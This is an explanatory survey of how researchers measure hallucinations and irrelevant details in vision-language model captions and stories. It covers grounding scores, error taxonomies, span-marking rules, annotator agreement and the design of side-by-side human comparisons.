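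The measure ignores verbs. "The man helped the boy" and "the man hit the boy" contain the same noun phrases and get the same score. In stories with relatively few noun phrases, both GROOViST and CLIPScore agreed poorly with the human ratings. Other weaknesses follow from the five steps. Because a phrase can be matched to any image, the score doesn't change if the story tells events in the wrong order. "Her sister" can also match any woman in the pictures.

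### The bonfire stories

A grounding score is hard to interpret without knowing what a good one looks like, since no rule states how much of a story the images should support. In their 2024 paper, Surikuchi and colleagues use the human story about the same photos as the yardstick. They score both stories for grounding (G), coherence (C) and lack of repetition (R). For coherence, a language model estimates how likely each sentence is to follow the sentences before it. The repetition measure counts shared words, and a score near 1 means little repetition. The distance between the human story H and the model's story M is the average difference:

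d = (|C_H − C_M| + |G_H − G_M| + |R_H − R_M|) / 3.

One example is a sequence of photos from a party around a fire. In the human story, friends come to a barbecue with a very large fire pit, roast hot dogs over the flame and drink a lot of beer. BLIP-2, a 2023 VLM, produced effectively three captions: people outside with beer and phones, a hot dog on a stick over a fire, and people in a room with a woman who looks surprised. A 2024 version of LLaVA wrote the liveliest text, in which one friend, "a bit too eager", drops a hot dog into the fire, the flames leap up, and everybody laughs and cheers.

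| Text | Coherence | Grounding | Lack of repetition | Distance from the human story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.968 | – |
| LLaVA | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.164 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.294 | 1.024 | 0.884 | 0.291 |

The last column follows from the formula. BLIP-2 has the best grounding score, higher even than the human story's, but its captions don't form a story. LLaVA has the best coherence score, but the coherence measure uses only the text, so the score would be the same for any set of photos.

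The human story and BLIP-2's captions were written independently, and both mention people, beer and a hot dog over a fire, so the photos very probably show these things. To support the accident LLaVA describes, one photo would have to show a hot dog falling into the flames or lying in them, ideally with a person holding an empty stick nearby. A hot dog on a stick above the fire is not enough, and neither are laughing faces, because people at parties laugh for many reasons. If one photo showed the hot dog on the stick and the next showed the stick bare, the accident would be a possible inference, but the friend might have eaten the hot dog. Even a clear photo of the fall could hardly show that eagerness caused it.

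Besides BLIP-2's text, the paper prints four others about these photos, written by models or people, and none of the four mentions a dropped hot dog. LLaVA probably invented this detail, though only the photos can confirm that.

LLaVA's low grounding score is not a sign of the accident. "A hot dog" and "the fire" should match the photos well, and the invented part is mainly the verb "dropped". Phrases such as "their joy" and "the memories" are more likely to have lowered the score. TAPM's story about the same party, in which the friends take pictures and enjoy the barbecue, has a similar score (0.597) but contains nothing as specific as the accident.

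Across the whole VIST test set, LLaVA had the smallest distance of the five models in the first comparison, 0.16, followed by TAPM, a model about 50 times smaller, with 0.214. Gado and colleagues later published much smaller distances on 900 sequences, down to 0.046 for their own model. The two sets of figures are not comparable. All six later distances fit a calculation that compares each model's average scores with the human averages, whereas Surikuchi and colleagues compare story with story. If one story scores 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, the average distance between stories is 0.3, but the distance between the averages is zero.

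### What people preferred, and why

Surikuchi and colleagues ran a side-by-side comparison to test whether a small distance meant a good story. They took 100 stories by LLaVA and 100 by an improved TAPM that used a newer language model, Llama 2. The improved TAPM had done about as well as LLaVA on the distance measure. Five volunteers saw each image sequence with the model's story and the human one, and could answer that the first was better, the second was better, both were similarly fine, or both were similarly bad. The instructions allowed stories to be imaginative "within reason" and gave naturalness, relation to the images and engagement as examples of what could make one story better.

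People preferred the human stories by a wide margin. They chose LLaVA's story over the human one in 16.6% of judgments and TAPM's in 6.2%. They probably chose the human story in 46% of judgments against LLaVA and 57% against TAPM. The text gives these figures as "46% vs 57%" but says people preferred the human story slightly more often over TAPM's than over LLaVA's, which would put the figures in the opposite order. The next sentence gives LLaVA's figure first, which supports the reading used here. If so, people judged the two stories similarly fine or similarly bad about 37% of the time for each model.

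The distance measure was somewhat related to these votes. For TAPM, the average distance was 0.279 where people preferred the human story and 0.243 where they saw no difference in quality. For LLaVA, the averages were 0.240 and 0.226, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both models were close to the human stories in grounding, coherence and repetition, but still lost most of the comparisons in which people chose a winner, so people must have cared about other things as well.

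When the researchers asked what made a story better, some judges said they used their own knowledge of the world to tell creative stories from hallucinated ones. They also tended to prefer stories that expressed emotion, and marked down those without an overall narrative.

Judges can prefer a story that is less grounded in the images. In one case, all five judges preferred a story about a couple's first meal after their wedding to a plain account of a dinner party, although the plain account scored higher for both grounding (1.341 against 0.815) and coherence (0.956 against 0.504). In another, all five preferred a human story about a company's holiday party to LLaVA's picture-by-picture description, which had nearly twice the grounding score. The human story ends with the co-workers staying until the restaurant closed, which photos of people at a table could hardly show.

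The example for hallucination compares two stories about Halloween pumpkins. In one, a pumpkin is angry because somebody has stolen his seeds, and he enters the house at night to take revenge. Four of the five judges either preferred the other, plainer story or rated this one as bad. But people remove the seeds when they carve a pumpkin, so the theft is also a joke based on what the photos show. Whether the story is creative or hallucinated depends on whether the judge accepts a pumpkin as its hero.

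The study is small, as its authors acknowledge, and the models are old. A more general problem is asking judges to choose the "better" story. Their votes then combine accuracy, style and emotion, so a story can win because of details that the images don't support.

### Error counts, and errors the images cannot reveal

Oliveira and de Matos counted errors by type. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model from 2025, on their dataset and compared the tuned model's stories with the untuned model's. The table gives the average number of errors per story.

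| Type of error | What it covers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A person or thing that is in none of the images | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Attribute | A wrong color, size or other visible property | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| Relationship | A wrong position, action or interaction | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Environment | An invented background or setting | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 4.06 | 3.56 |

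Other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counted the errors, and no person checked the counts. The models' agreement on hallucinations was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The drop of half an error per story is therefore uncertain. The judge models may also have counted few relationship errors because they missed them, since it is easier to see that a hat is absent than that two people are not arguing.

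Stories with a low error count can still contain a lot of invention, because the prompt for the training stories encouraged the model to make up names, backstories, motives and relationships that were plausible given the images. A judge has to separate these permitted inventions from the errors in the table. In "the sisters embraced", for example, "sisters" may be a permitted invention and "embraced" an error.

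Researchers can check some of these inventions against another source when the images come from films. In *StoryMovie*, Oliveira and de Matos (2026) count a story as wrong if it turns family members into lovers or gives a line of dialogue to the wrong person, even if every person and object in it is in the picture. They matched film scripts, which name the speakers, with subtitles, which give the times, and used the result to produce 1,757 stories with the films' own names, dialogue and relationships. Their earlier model had tended to call characters John or Sarah and to fill in stock lines such as "We need to get out of here".

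After training on the new stories, the model did better in two tests, which again used no human judges. In the first, DeepSeek V3 judged its stories closer to the subtitles than the earlier model's in 48.5% of comparisons and further from them in 38.0%. In the second, GPT-5 wrote multiple-choice questions from the scripts of 38 scenes and then answered them using only the stories. It got 94.7% of the questions about relationships right with the new model's stories and 55.3% with the earlier model's.

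The model probably did not read these relationships from the images. The stories come from at most 77 films, an average of more than 20 stories per film, and the researchers divided the stories at random into training and test sets. Scenes from the same film almost certainly ended up in both, so the model could have learned in training who was married to whom.

The test also uses a different standard of truth from a comparison with images. If a story calls two people in a kitchen brother and sister, the script may confirm it, but a judge who sees only the pictures has no more reason to accept "brother and sister" than "husband and wife". The judge can mark both as unverifiable under a strict rule or accept both as reasonable invention under a looser one, but marking only one would require guessing about the film.

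## Marking the unsupported and irrelevant words

Judges need a shared rule about which details count as errors. Span annotation makes the rule explicit, because the judge has to select the wrong words and give a reason for each selection. Mickus and colleagues published detailed instructions for this work with SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three people marked each answer independently. Five open VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers. People wrote another 400, each with a deliberate mistake. The researchers machine-translated these 400 into the other three languages, correcting the translations by hand where necessary, which added 1,200 more.

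The questions come from two collections that tend to provoke errors. One includes questions with false premises, and the other includes images of unusual things such as three-legged cats. SHEEP is therefore a good source of difficult cases, but its error rates are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary holiday photographs.

### Five labels for errors

The annotators, mostly European university students, gave each marked span one of five labels.

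| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The image does not show the thing, property or event | "a dog nearby" when there is no dog |
| Mischaracterization | The image shows it, but the text describes it wrongly | a van called a "bus" |
| OCR problem | The text misreads writing in the image | "SHOP" for a sign that says "STOP" |
| Miscounting | The text gives the wrong quantity of something visible | "three people" when there are two |
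| Other | Nothing else fits, and the annotator explains why in a comment | |

OCR stands for optical character recognition, the reading of text in images by computer.

The guidelines also specify which label to use in some cases that could fit two. If a shop sign offers 50% off and the answer gives 30%, the error is a misreading, not a miscount. If the answer quotes a sign that isn't there, the error is an invention. A wrong position, such as a cup "on the table" when somebody is holding it, is a mischaracterization.

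Invention and mischaracterization are harder to separate. If a book lies on a table and the text mentions an apple there, the model may have invented the apple or misidentified the book. When Mickus and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with the type of error each writer had intended, confusion between these two labels was one of the main sources of disagreement. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, found that the two labels cover 84.5% of the marked spans in the English training set. Anyone who only wants to find and correct errors could merge the two labels.

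### How much of the text to mark

Under the guidelines, annotators should mark the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to make the answer correct. If a shirt is blue and the text calls it green, the annotator marks "green" but not "shirt". Annotators should also mark each error separately, prefer content words such as nouns and adjectives, and mark whole sentences only when necessary.

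These instructions don't always lead to the same span. Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, give the example of an answer that says "There are five apples and a banana" about a picture of exactly three apples. They mark "five" as a miscount and "a banana" as an invention. But somebody correcting the sentence would have to delete "and a banana", and an annotator who prefers content words would mark only "banana". All three spans identify the same error, but they score differently on any measure that counts characters.

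People differ much more than this in practice. Mickus and colleagues print a French answer of two sentences, which says that a black sheep is eating grass and that its lowered head shows this. All three annotators labeled the claim an invention. One of them marked four phrases: the sheep, the eating, the sentence's opening about the lowered head, and the repeated claim that it was grazing. Another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. The usual measure of how well two sets of marks match is intersection over union:

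IoU = (characters that both people marked) / (characters that at least one of them marked).

Together, the first two annotators marked 127 characters, 74 of which they both marked, so their IoU is 74 / 127 = 0.58. The other two pairs score 0.54 and 0.66. All three annotators agreed that the answer was wrong and agreed on the type of error, but the average IoU across the three pairs is only 0.59.

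Long marks often include correct details that depend on a wrong one. Suppose a text mistakes a bus for a tram and then correctly describes its red doors. Under the rule of fewest characters, the annotator should mark only "tram", because changing that word to "bus" corrects the text. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that SHEEP's annotators were inconsistent about such details. A worked example in the instructions would probably help more than a general warning to mark conservatively.

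### Inferences the image makes plain

SHEEP's guidelines allow some inferences, since almost any description goes a little beyond the pixels and a strict rule against everything unverifiable would be hard to apply. Annotators should accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but mark "This is a beach in Thailand" if the beach could be almost anywhere in the tropics. They should accept "teacher" for a man standing in front of a classroom of students, but not if nothing around him indicates his job. They should mark "Mexican" in a description of a restaurant if nothing in the image, including the food, suggests Mexican cooking.

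The text may even state a cause if the image supports it. For example, it may say that a man is sad because he lost his job if the image shows him looking sad and packing up his office belongings, along with a termination notice.

One way to apply the rule is to imagine another photograph that looks the same but for which the claim is false. This is easy for the beach, which could be in Mexico, and for the man, who could be an accountant. It is harder for the street, but still possible, because other cities have copies of the Eiffel Tower. The rule requires good evidence rather than certainty, so that possibility alone doesn't make the claim unsupported.

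Annotators' own knowledge still affects what they mark. An annotator who recognizes a mountain may accept its name, while one who doesn't may mark the name as unverifiable. Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators had marked some correctly inferred locations as hallucinations and had treated general facts inconsistently. For example, an answer about a particular cat included "Cats typically have four legs", which is true but doesn't describe the cat in the picture.

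The guidelines treat hedges separately from the claims they introduce. If an answer says "It looks like there is a cat under the bench" and there is no cat, the annotator marks "cat" and leaves "It looks like" alone. Without this rule, a model could avoid every mark by adding "possibly" to each sentence. The rule is less clear for claims about appearances. "They seem to be sisters" may be fair if two faces look similar, even though the picture can't confirm that they are sisters. Instructions to annotators should include an example like this and show the expected marking.

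### Finer categories, single words and whole sentences

*Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses eight categories of hallucination and ranks them by severity. Its annotators worked on captions of news photographs.

| Severity | Categories |
|---|---|
| Alarming | Unrelated content, a wrong identity, a wrong place |
| Mild | A distorted overall impression, a wrong gender, confusion between kinds of things |
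| Low | Misread text, a wrong count |

In one example, a model captioned a photograph of Sam Altman as Sergey Brin. In another, a model placed a Newfoundland coast in Brittany. SHEEP would probably label both as mischaracterizations. With the finer scheme, a developer can see that the problem is recognizing faces or places, which could help in choosing what to fix.

The severity levels are less useful because they are fixed by category, while the harm depends on what the reader does with the text. A misread number is rated "low" even if it is the dose on a medicine bottle. Naming the wrong region of coast is rated "alarming", even for a reader who only wanted to know whether the picture shows cliffs. It would be better to judge severity for a stated use.

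The scheme also allows only one category per sentence. Rawte and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a caption contains two kinds of error. In their example, a model's caption describes four people, all female, but the image shows five people, two of them men.

For *ZINA*, a paper on finding and correcting errors in image descriptions, 211 annotators clicked on single words and put each into one of six categories: object, attribute, number, spatial relation, text in the image, or fact. "Fact" covers errors about named people and things, such as calling Bill Gates "Steve Jobs". The team took the categories for objects, attributes and relations from earlier work and added text and fact. After a trial with 200 samples revealed many errors of number and grammar, the team added a category for number but told annotators to ignore grammar, since an ungrammatical sentence can still describe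 the picture correctly.

This scheme avoids the difficulty with the apple and the book, because "apple" is an object error whether the model invented the apple or mistook the book for one. But its categories don't clearly cover actions. "Attribute" covers adjectives and adverbs, and "relation" covers position, so a judge has no obvious category for "hit" in "the man hit the boy" when the image shows the man helping him. SHEEP puts wrong activities under mischaracterization.

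In *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled whole sentences correct, incorrect or unknown. They used "unknown" when the image couldn't show whether a sentence was correct, for example because an object was too small to make out or the text described a smell. The researchers chose sentences partly because judgments about exact spans are more subjective, and because marking a sentence incorrect already shows a checker roughly where to look. They later added span marks and error types for closer analysis.

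Five workers judged each sentence in AlignBench. The researchers merged the answers by majority vote, reviewed the results and moved sentences that were hard to judge into "unknown". They left the unknown sentences out of their figures. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the unverifiable claims that SHEEP's annotators would mark. A model that invents details an image can't show, such as smells and breezes, would therefore do worse under SHEEP's rules than under AlignBench's.

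Of the 89,473 sentences that remained, 17.3% were incorrect. The rate was 8.2% for GPT-4o's descriptions and 26.6% for those by ShareGPT4V, an older open model. Incorrect sentences were most common in the second to fourth positions and least common in the first. This partly qualifies the advice to start checking at the end of a long description, because errors can begin right after the first sentence.

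### One caption marked under each scheme

Suppose a photograph shows a woman and a girl on a bench with the Eiffel Tower behind them. Three pigeons stand on the path, and beside the bench is a litter bin with a gray lid. There is no cat. A model writes:

"Five pigeons and a cat stand near a mother and her daughter on a bench in Paris. The Eiffel Tower behind them opened in 1889. The litter bin beside the bench has a gray lid."

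The table applies the three schemes. Where the published instructions don't settle a case, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Detail | SHEEP | ZINA | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five" | Mark as miscounting | Mark as number | Sentence 1 is incorrect |
| "cat" | Mark as invention | Mark as object | Sentence 1 is incorrect |
| "mother", "daughter" | Mark both, but the label is unclear | Unclear | Sentence 1 is already incorrect |
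| "in Paris" | Accept | Accept | No effect |
| "opened in 1889" | Mark, probably as invention | Accept, because the fact is right | Sentence 2 is unknown |
| "gray lid" | Accept | Accept | Sentence 3 is correct |

The wrong count and the mention of a cat are easy to find and correct. An annotator only has to look at the path, change "Five" to "Three", and delete the cat.

The relationship is a typical assumption. The woman could be the girl's aunt, teacher or neighbor, so SHEEP's rule for the man who may be a teacher applies here. Changing "mother" to "woman" and "her daughter" to "a girl" removes the assumption. None of the labels fits well, because the text doesn't invent the two people and nobody can tell whether it describes them wrongly. An annotator could justify "invention" because the image shows no family relationship, or "mischaracterization" because it does show the people. A team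 that expects many claims of this kind might add a sixth label, "unverifiable", to separate them from plain mistakes like the cat.

If the caption were part of a story, the instructions might permit the family relationship, but the cat would normally still be an error.

The year is correct but can't be verified from the photograph, so it gets a mark under SHEEP's strict rule. It gets none under ZINA's instructions, which concern errors. Either approach can be right, depending on the aim. The year doesn't belong in the text if the aim is to measure what the model got from the photograph, but a judge who wants to keep false statements off a website can look the year up and accept it.

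The error rate also depends on the unit. Under SHEEP's rules, 7 of the caption's 35 words are marked, or 20%. Under AlignBench's rules, the unknown sentence is left out and one of the other two is incorrect, or 50%. Counting whole captions gives 100%. Scores for finding errors vary in a similar way. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of how researchers measure hallucination detection, reports that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the size of the marked units and the measure. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same unit and the same rules.

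### A second question for irrelevant details

None of the schemes has a mark for the gray lid, because that detail is true. Even SHEEP's "Other" label covers only hallucinations.

To find such a detail, the judge has to ask a second question, which is whether the detail serves the caption's stated purpose. Suppose a tourist office uses the photograph on a page about places to sit for visitors who can't walk far. The judge could reread the caption and ask whether each detail helps a reader find somewhere to sit. The bench and its position near the tower help, but the lid and the pigeons don't, even after somebody corrects the number of pigeons. If the city used the same photograph to announce its new litter bins, the lid might be the most useful detail in the caption.

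The judge should record these answers separately from the correctness marks, because one detail can fail both tests. The cat, for example, is unsupported and also useless to somebody looking for a bench. SHEEP doesn't allow overlapping spans, so a second mark would need its own layer or a copy of the text. Judging correctness before reading the purpose may also make the judge less tempted to excuse a useful error, though none of these studies tested that order.

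In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues collected relevance ratings for 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia, each shown with its article's title, opening paragraph, relevant section and visible caption. Using questions from the 2022 study by Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, raters scored relevance and "extra information unnecessary for making the image accessible" separately. They also rated how much the description added to the surrounding text and how good it was overall.

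The clearest effect of context was that participants gave lower overall ratings to descriptions that repeated the visible caption word for word. Such a description can be accurate and on topic, but it tells readers nothing they haven't already read in the caption. A judge who saw only the image and the description could not have noticed the repetition.

The ratings are weaker evidence about how relevance changes from one article to another. Kreiss and colleagues use another photograph of a sculpture in a park to argue that what a description needs depends on the article. However, participants rated each description only in its own article, so the study didn't test whether they would rate it differently in another. They also rated whole descriptions rather than marking particular words. Marking irrelevant words is a natural extension of the method, but the study doesn't show how well judges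 would agree on which words are irrelevant.

Longer descriptions tended to get somewhat higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.27), so a high overall rating doesn't mean that every detail was needed. The researchers excluded 190 of their 358 participants because they said that a description identical to the caption added a fair amount of information. A task about relevance probably needs a similar check, because a careless answer is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion.

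Neither set of marks can show an omission, such as an unmentioned sign saying the bench is closed for repairs. To find omissions, the judge also needs to ask a question such as "What does this reader need to know that the text doesn't mention?"

### How well annotators agree

Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on the labels by comparing the first span that each annotator marked in an answer. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.37 for randomly chosen model outputs, 0.59 for the errors that people wrote, and 0.45 for a third group, which they selected with a model's help to include more of the rarer error types.

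The human-written errors were easier to agree on partly because each answer was supposed to contain only one type of error, which the annotator had to be able to find from the image without looking anything up. Model outputs can contain several types of error, as well as claims that nobody can settle. The 0.37 is therefore a better guide to the agreement a team can expect when marking real model output.

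The score also depends on which span the researchers compare. When they used each annotator's longest span instead of the first, agreement fell to 0.33 for the random outputs and 0.44 for the human-written ones. Agreement on the exact words was also low. For English model outputs, the average IoU between two annotators' marks was 0.35, or 0.25 when the labels also had to match.

Rawte and colleagues report much higher agreement, between 0.78 and 0.85, on whether a caption contained a hallucination and on its category. But the only annotators were four student interns. They judged whole sentences, had the original news text beside each photograph and settled the categories through discussion. The researchers also left out rare types of error. These conditions make agreement easier, so the figures don't show that eight categories are more reliable than five.

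Annotators can disagree without being careless, because some accept an inference that others reject, and some mark a phrase where others mark a word. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80% to 86% of the highlighted characters in SHEEP, depending on the language, had a mark from only one of the three annotators. Athar and colleagues give a lower figure for spans in the English training set, where 71.2% had a mark from only one annotator, 20.7% from two and 8.1% from all three. The difference may be partly because one person's very long mark, like the one covering the whole answer about the sheep, adds many characters but few spans.

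### How the counting rule changes the error rate

When annotators disagree, someone has to decide how many of them must mark a span for it to count as an error. Athar and colleagues report that 74.7% of the answers in the English training set contain at least one marked span. This figure includes every answer marked by any of the three annotators, so a typical annotator may have found errors in a smaller share.

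Suppose each annotator flags a share p of the texts, independently of the others. The chance that nobody flags a given text is (1 − p)³, so the share with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)³.

If p is 37%, this gives 1 − 0.63³ = 75%, almost exactly the reported figure. Three people who each find an error in little more than a third of the texts can therefore produce a rate of three quarters. (The 37% has nothing to do with the label agreement of 0.37.)

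Real annotators are not independent, because an obvious error attracts marks from all of them. The published agreement makes a better estimate possible. For English model outputs, agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.47, which on the scale that Mickus and colleagues used for this question means that two annotators gave the same answer 73.5% of the time. They disagreed in the other 26.5% of cases. Whenever three people split two against one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of texts with a split vote is

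0.265 × 3 / 2 = 0.40.

No annotator flagged about 25% of the texts, which leaves about 35% that all three flagged. Mickus and colleagues also report that most individual annotations of model outputs contained no marks. If that holds for English, each annotator flagged just under half of the texts, and only one annotator marked an error in most of the split votes.

| Rule for counting a text as wrong | Three independent annotators, each flagging 37% | Estimate for SHEEP's English model outputs |
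|---|---|---|
| At least one person flagged it | 75% | 75% |
| At least two people flagged it | 31% | 35–40% |
| All three people flagged it | 5% | 35% |

The right-hand column is approximate because it combines figures for slightly different sets of answers. It still shows that the choice of rule can halve the error rate even when the texts and marks stay the same.

The same effect appears in the Wikipedia descriptions that Kreiss and colleagues studied. At least one participant reported possibly wrong information for 25 of the 204 images (12%), but more than half of the participants who rated the description did so for only six (3%). Adding annotators widens the gap. If five people each flag 37% of texts independently, 90% of texts get at least one flag, but a majority flags only 27%.

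The best rule depends on what the marks are for. Somebody correcting a text before publication should look at every mark, since checking a false alarm takes little time and one careful annotator may have noticed what the others missed. Vázquez and colleagues' results for a baseline that marks nothing imply that all three annotators left only about 1.3% of the English human-written answers unmarked, compared with 29.6% of randomly chosen model outputs. The human-written answers were all supposed to contain a mistake, so three people together rarely miss an answer completely, although some of their marks may be on the wrong words.

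A majority rule is usually safer for comparing two models, because one unusually strict annotator can't decide the result. But it can hide real errors that are hard to see, so when the models are close, it is worth rechecking text that only one annotator marked. SHEEP records the share of annotators who marked each character (one third, two thirds or all). A team that stores its marks this way can apply either rule later, and should state which one it used whenever it reports an error rate.

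## Setting up a side-by-side comparison

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge chooses which of two texts would serve a reader better. Marking spans shows which words are wrong, but it doesn't settle this choice when, for example, one description includes a cup that isn't in the picture and the other is correct but leaves out half the picture. Each vote takes one click, so most of the work is deciding beforehand what the judges will see and which questions they will answer.

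*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting platform on which annotators compared detailed image descriptions by 14 VLMs and by people. The team collected 6,522 votes between October 2024 and February 2025. Each vote took 142 seconds on average, or about 257 hours in total. GPT-4o's descriptions did as well as the human ones or better, while most open models did worse. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the procedure is still a useful guide for new tests.

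### Comparing, rating or ranking

Cheng and colleagues began by asking annotators to score single descriptions from 1 to 5. Most descriptions covered the main content of the image, so the annotators struggled to choose an exact score and often disagreed. The team then had annotators compare two descriptions at a time. A strict judge and a lenient one may give the same description a 2 and a 4, but they can still agree that it is better than another description.

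A second text can also alert the judge to an error. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used side-by-side votes to check the captions for a collection of about 104 million images. In one example, one caption describes a family of three, including a baby, while another caption of the same photograph describes a newborn, an older brother and both parents. At most one can be right, so a judge who reads both has a reason to count the people.

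Ratings are more practical than side-by-side comparisons when there are many texts about the same images. In *Context-aware Visual Storytelling with Visual Prefix Tuning and Contrastive Learning*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2024) compared eight stories for each of 100 image sequences. They paid 75 people to score single stories from 1 to 5 for visual grounding, coherence, interest and informativeness. Each story received about three sets of scores, or 2,400 in total. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so three votes on every pair would have required 8,400 comparisons.

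Ratings also give a rough idea of how good the texts are, which a comparison between two texts doesn't. The human stories, for example, averaged 4.10 for grounding but only 3.10 for interest. However, ratings may not separate similar models. Song and colleagues' best version scored 3.20 for grounding and the older model TAPM scored 3.16, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Judges can rank more than two texts at once. In *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling*, Passadakis, Song and Gatt (2025) had ten people rank seven stories for each image sequence on five criteria. Each ranking gives the results of 21 pairwise comparisons, but the judge has to read about 330 words, going by the average lengths in the paper, and sort the stories five times. The average position is also always 4, so a ranking can't show whether all the stories are excellent or all are full of errors.

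Pairs are a good compromise for finding bad details because the judge has only two texts to check against the images. *TARN-VIST* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used pairs for stories, and 20 volunteers compared its model's output with that of two earlier models. The table summarizes the five studies.

| Study | Task for the judge | Material | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Choose the better of two descriptions, or a tie | Everyday photographs | Graduate students, including four authors |
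| Aubin and colleagues | Choose the better of two captions, "neither" or "both are good" | Pool of 5,000 images | Paid annotators in the Philippines |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Compare two stories on three criteria, with a neutral option | 100 sampled stories | 20 volunteers |
| Song and colleagues | Score one story on four criteria | 100 image sequences | 75 paid raters |
| Passadakis and colleagues | Rank seven stories on five criteria | 60 image sequences | 10 participants |

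### Which images and which texts

The images should resemble those that the model will describe in use. Cheng and colleagues took theirs from DOCCI, a set of high-resolution photographs of everyday scenes, each with a long description written by a person. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to artwork or medical images. The DOCCI photographs were also too new to be in the training data of most models at the time. Newer models may have been trained on them, so a new test should include unpublished photographs.

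A team needs a random sample to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. It can add a second set of difficult images to see what kinds of mistakes the model can make, using the failures that Cheng and colleagues print as a guide to what to include. One model read a clock as 1:53 when it showed about 1:07. Another described a row of tomato slices as five artistic shields. A third said a gray cat had a raised paw, but the paw belonged to a second cat that the description never mentioned. The team should report the results for the two sets separately, because combining them would make the error rate look too high.

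A comparison of stories should sample whole sequences, preferably only one from each album, because five sequences from the same wedding test much the same thing.

Which texts to compare depends on what the team wants to know. Comparing texts from two models shows which model to use, but both may be poor. To see how far a model is from a familiar standard, the team can compare its text with a person's, though people miss things too. In one of CapArena's examples, GPT-4o mentions a poster in a window behind a yacht, and the human description leaves out the poster.

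Both models should receive equivalent instructions. Cheng and colleagues wrote ten similar prompts and checked that they produced descriptions of similar length and quality. Aubin and colleagues gave two models the prompt "Describe this image" but asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to cover the main objects, their relationships, the scene and the style. Gemini's captions did well in the votes, but its prompt may partly explain why.

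When a comparison includes many models, the team also has to decide which ones to pair. CapArena's 14 models and the human writers form 105 possible pairings, so its 6,522 votes come to an average of about 62 per pairing. The platform favored the pairings for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. A test of two models is simpler, since both can describe every image. In either case, the team should choose the images and pairings before looking at the results. *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), a study of captions for video with sound, sampled pairs without regard to which method had won.

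### Hiding the source and showing the images

Judges should not know who or what wrote each text. The annotators in *Devils in Question Relay* saw neither the methods' names nor the scores that a judge model had given the captions. But hiding names may not be enough, because a judge who has read a few dozen pairs could learn to recognize a writer's habits. Among CapArena's printed examples, Llama 3.2's description of a mural has a bold heading, and one of the human descriptions misspells "yacht". Removing the formatting from all texts takes away one of these clues. Correcting the spelling would also help, but it changes the text the judges are assessing, so the team should report any corrections.

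The order of the two texts also matters, because a judge may favor the one on the left or the one they read first. A coin toss for each pair is fair in the long run, but in 100 pairs one model could easily come first 58 times. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on image editing, put its own result first in odd-numbered cases and the competing result first in even-numbered cases. This balances the order exactly, but a judge who notices the pattern can tell which result is which. A safer method is to put each model first in exactly half of the pairs and then shuffle the pairs. The team should also record which text came first, to check later whether position affected the votes.

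Judges can miss errors when photographs are displayed too small. If a laptop screen 1,500 pixels wide shows five photographs in a row, each is 300 pixels wide. If the originals are 3,000 pixels wide, 60-pixel-high lettering on a sign shrinks to 6 pixels, and few people could tell whether a story misquotes it. Judges therefore need a way to open each photograph at full size. Song and colleagues included instructions for zooming in with different kinds of computers and phones.

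All the photographs in a sequence should stay available, in order, while the judge reads, since any of them may support a detail. Both stories should also be visible at the same time if the screen is large enough.

In *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (2026), another image-editing study, all participants used the same laptop with the same display settings. This control is important for judging subtle colors. For most descriptions, excluding small screens and asking judges to turn off display modes that change colors is probably enough.

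### One question or several

Cheng and colleagues asked people for one vote per pair of descriptions, based mainly on precision and informativeness. Precision is how closely a description matches the details of the image, including colors, quantities, positions and posture. Informativeness is how much of the important content it covers. For an image of an otter, "a small animal" is precise but less informative than "an otter."

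In one pair, Qwen2-VL-72B described a kitten standing on its hind legs and reaching for a stick in a dog's mouth. The human writer correctly described the kitten as leaping at the dog's face, and won on precision. In another, Llama 3.2 called the figure in a mural "a woman", while GPT-4o suggested a deity or spiritual figure. The annotator preferred GPT-4o's description because it was more informative.

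Under the guidelines, annotators should heavily penalize a description that mentions something clearly absent from the image. The guidelines don't specify the size of the penalty, so each annotator decides how many omissions are as bad as one invented object. A wrong color counts against precision but doesn't incur this heavy penalty.

Another rule keeps long descriptions from winning on length alone. If two descriptions are equally informative, the shorter one is at least as good, and annotators should mark down wordy or repetitive text. This gives them a reason to penalize irrelevant details. The guidelines also suggest imagining a visually impaired person who has asked for a description, but they don't say what the person needs it for.

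Aubin and colleagues also asked for a single vote but listed accuracy, hallucinations, completeness, specificity and objectivity as criteria. They warned judges that long captions may sound detailed but contain made-up content. They defined objectivity as describing what is visible without interpreting it. By that criterion, the mural caption with the plain "woman" might have beaten the one with the spiritual figure. Two studies with different criteria can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same pair without either making a mistake.

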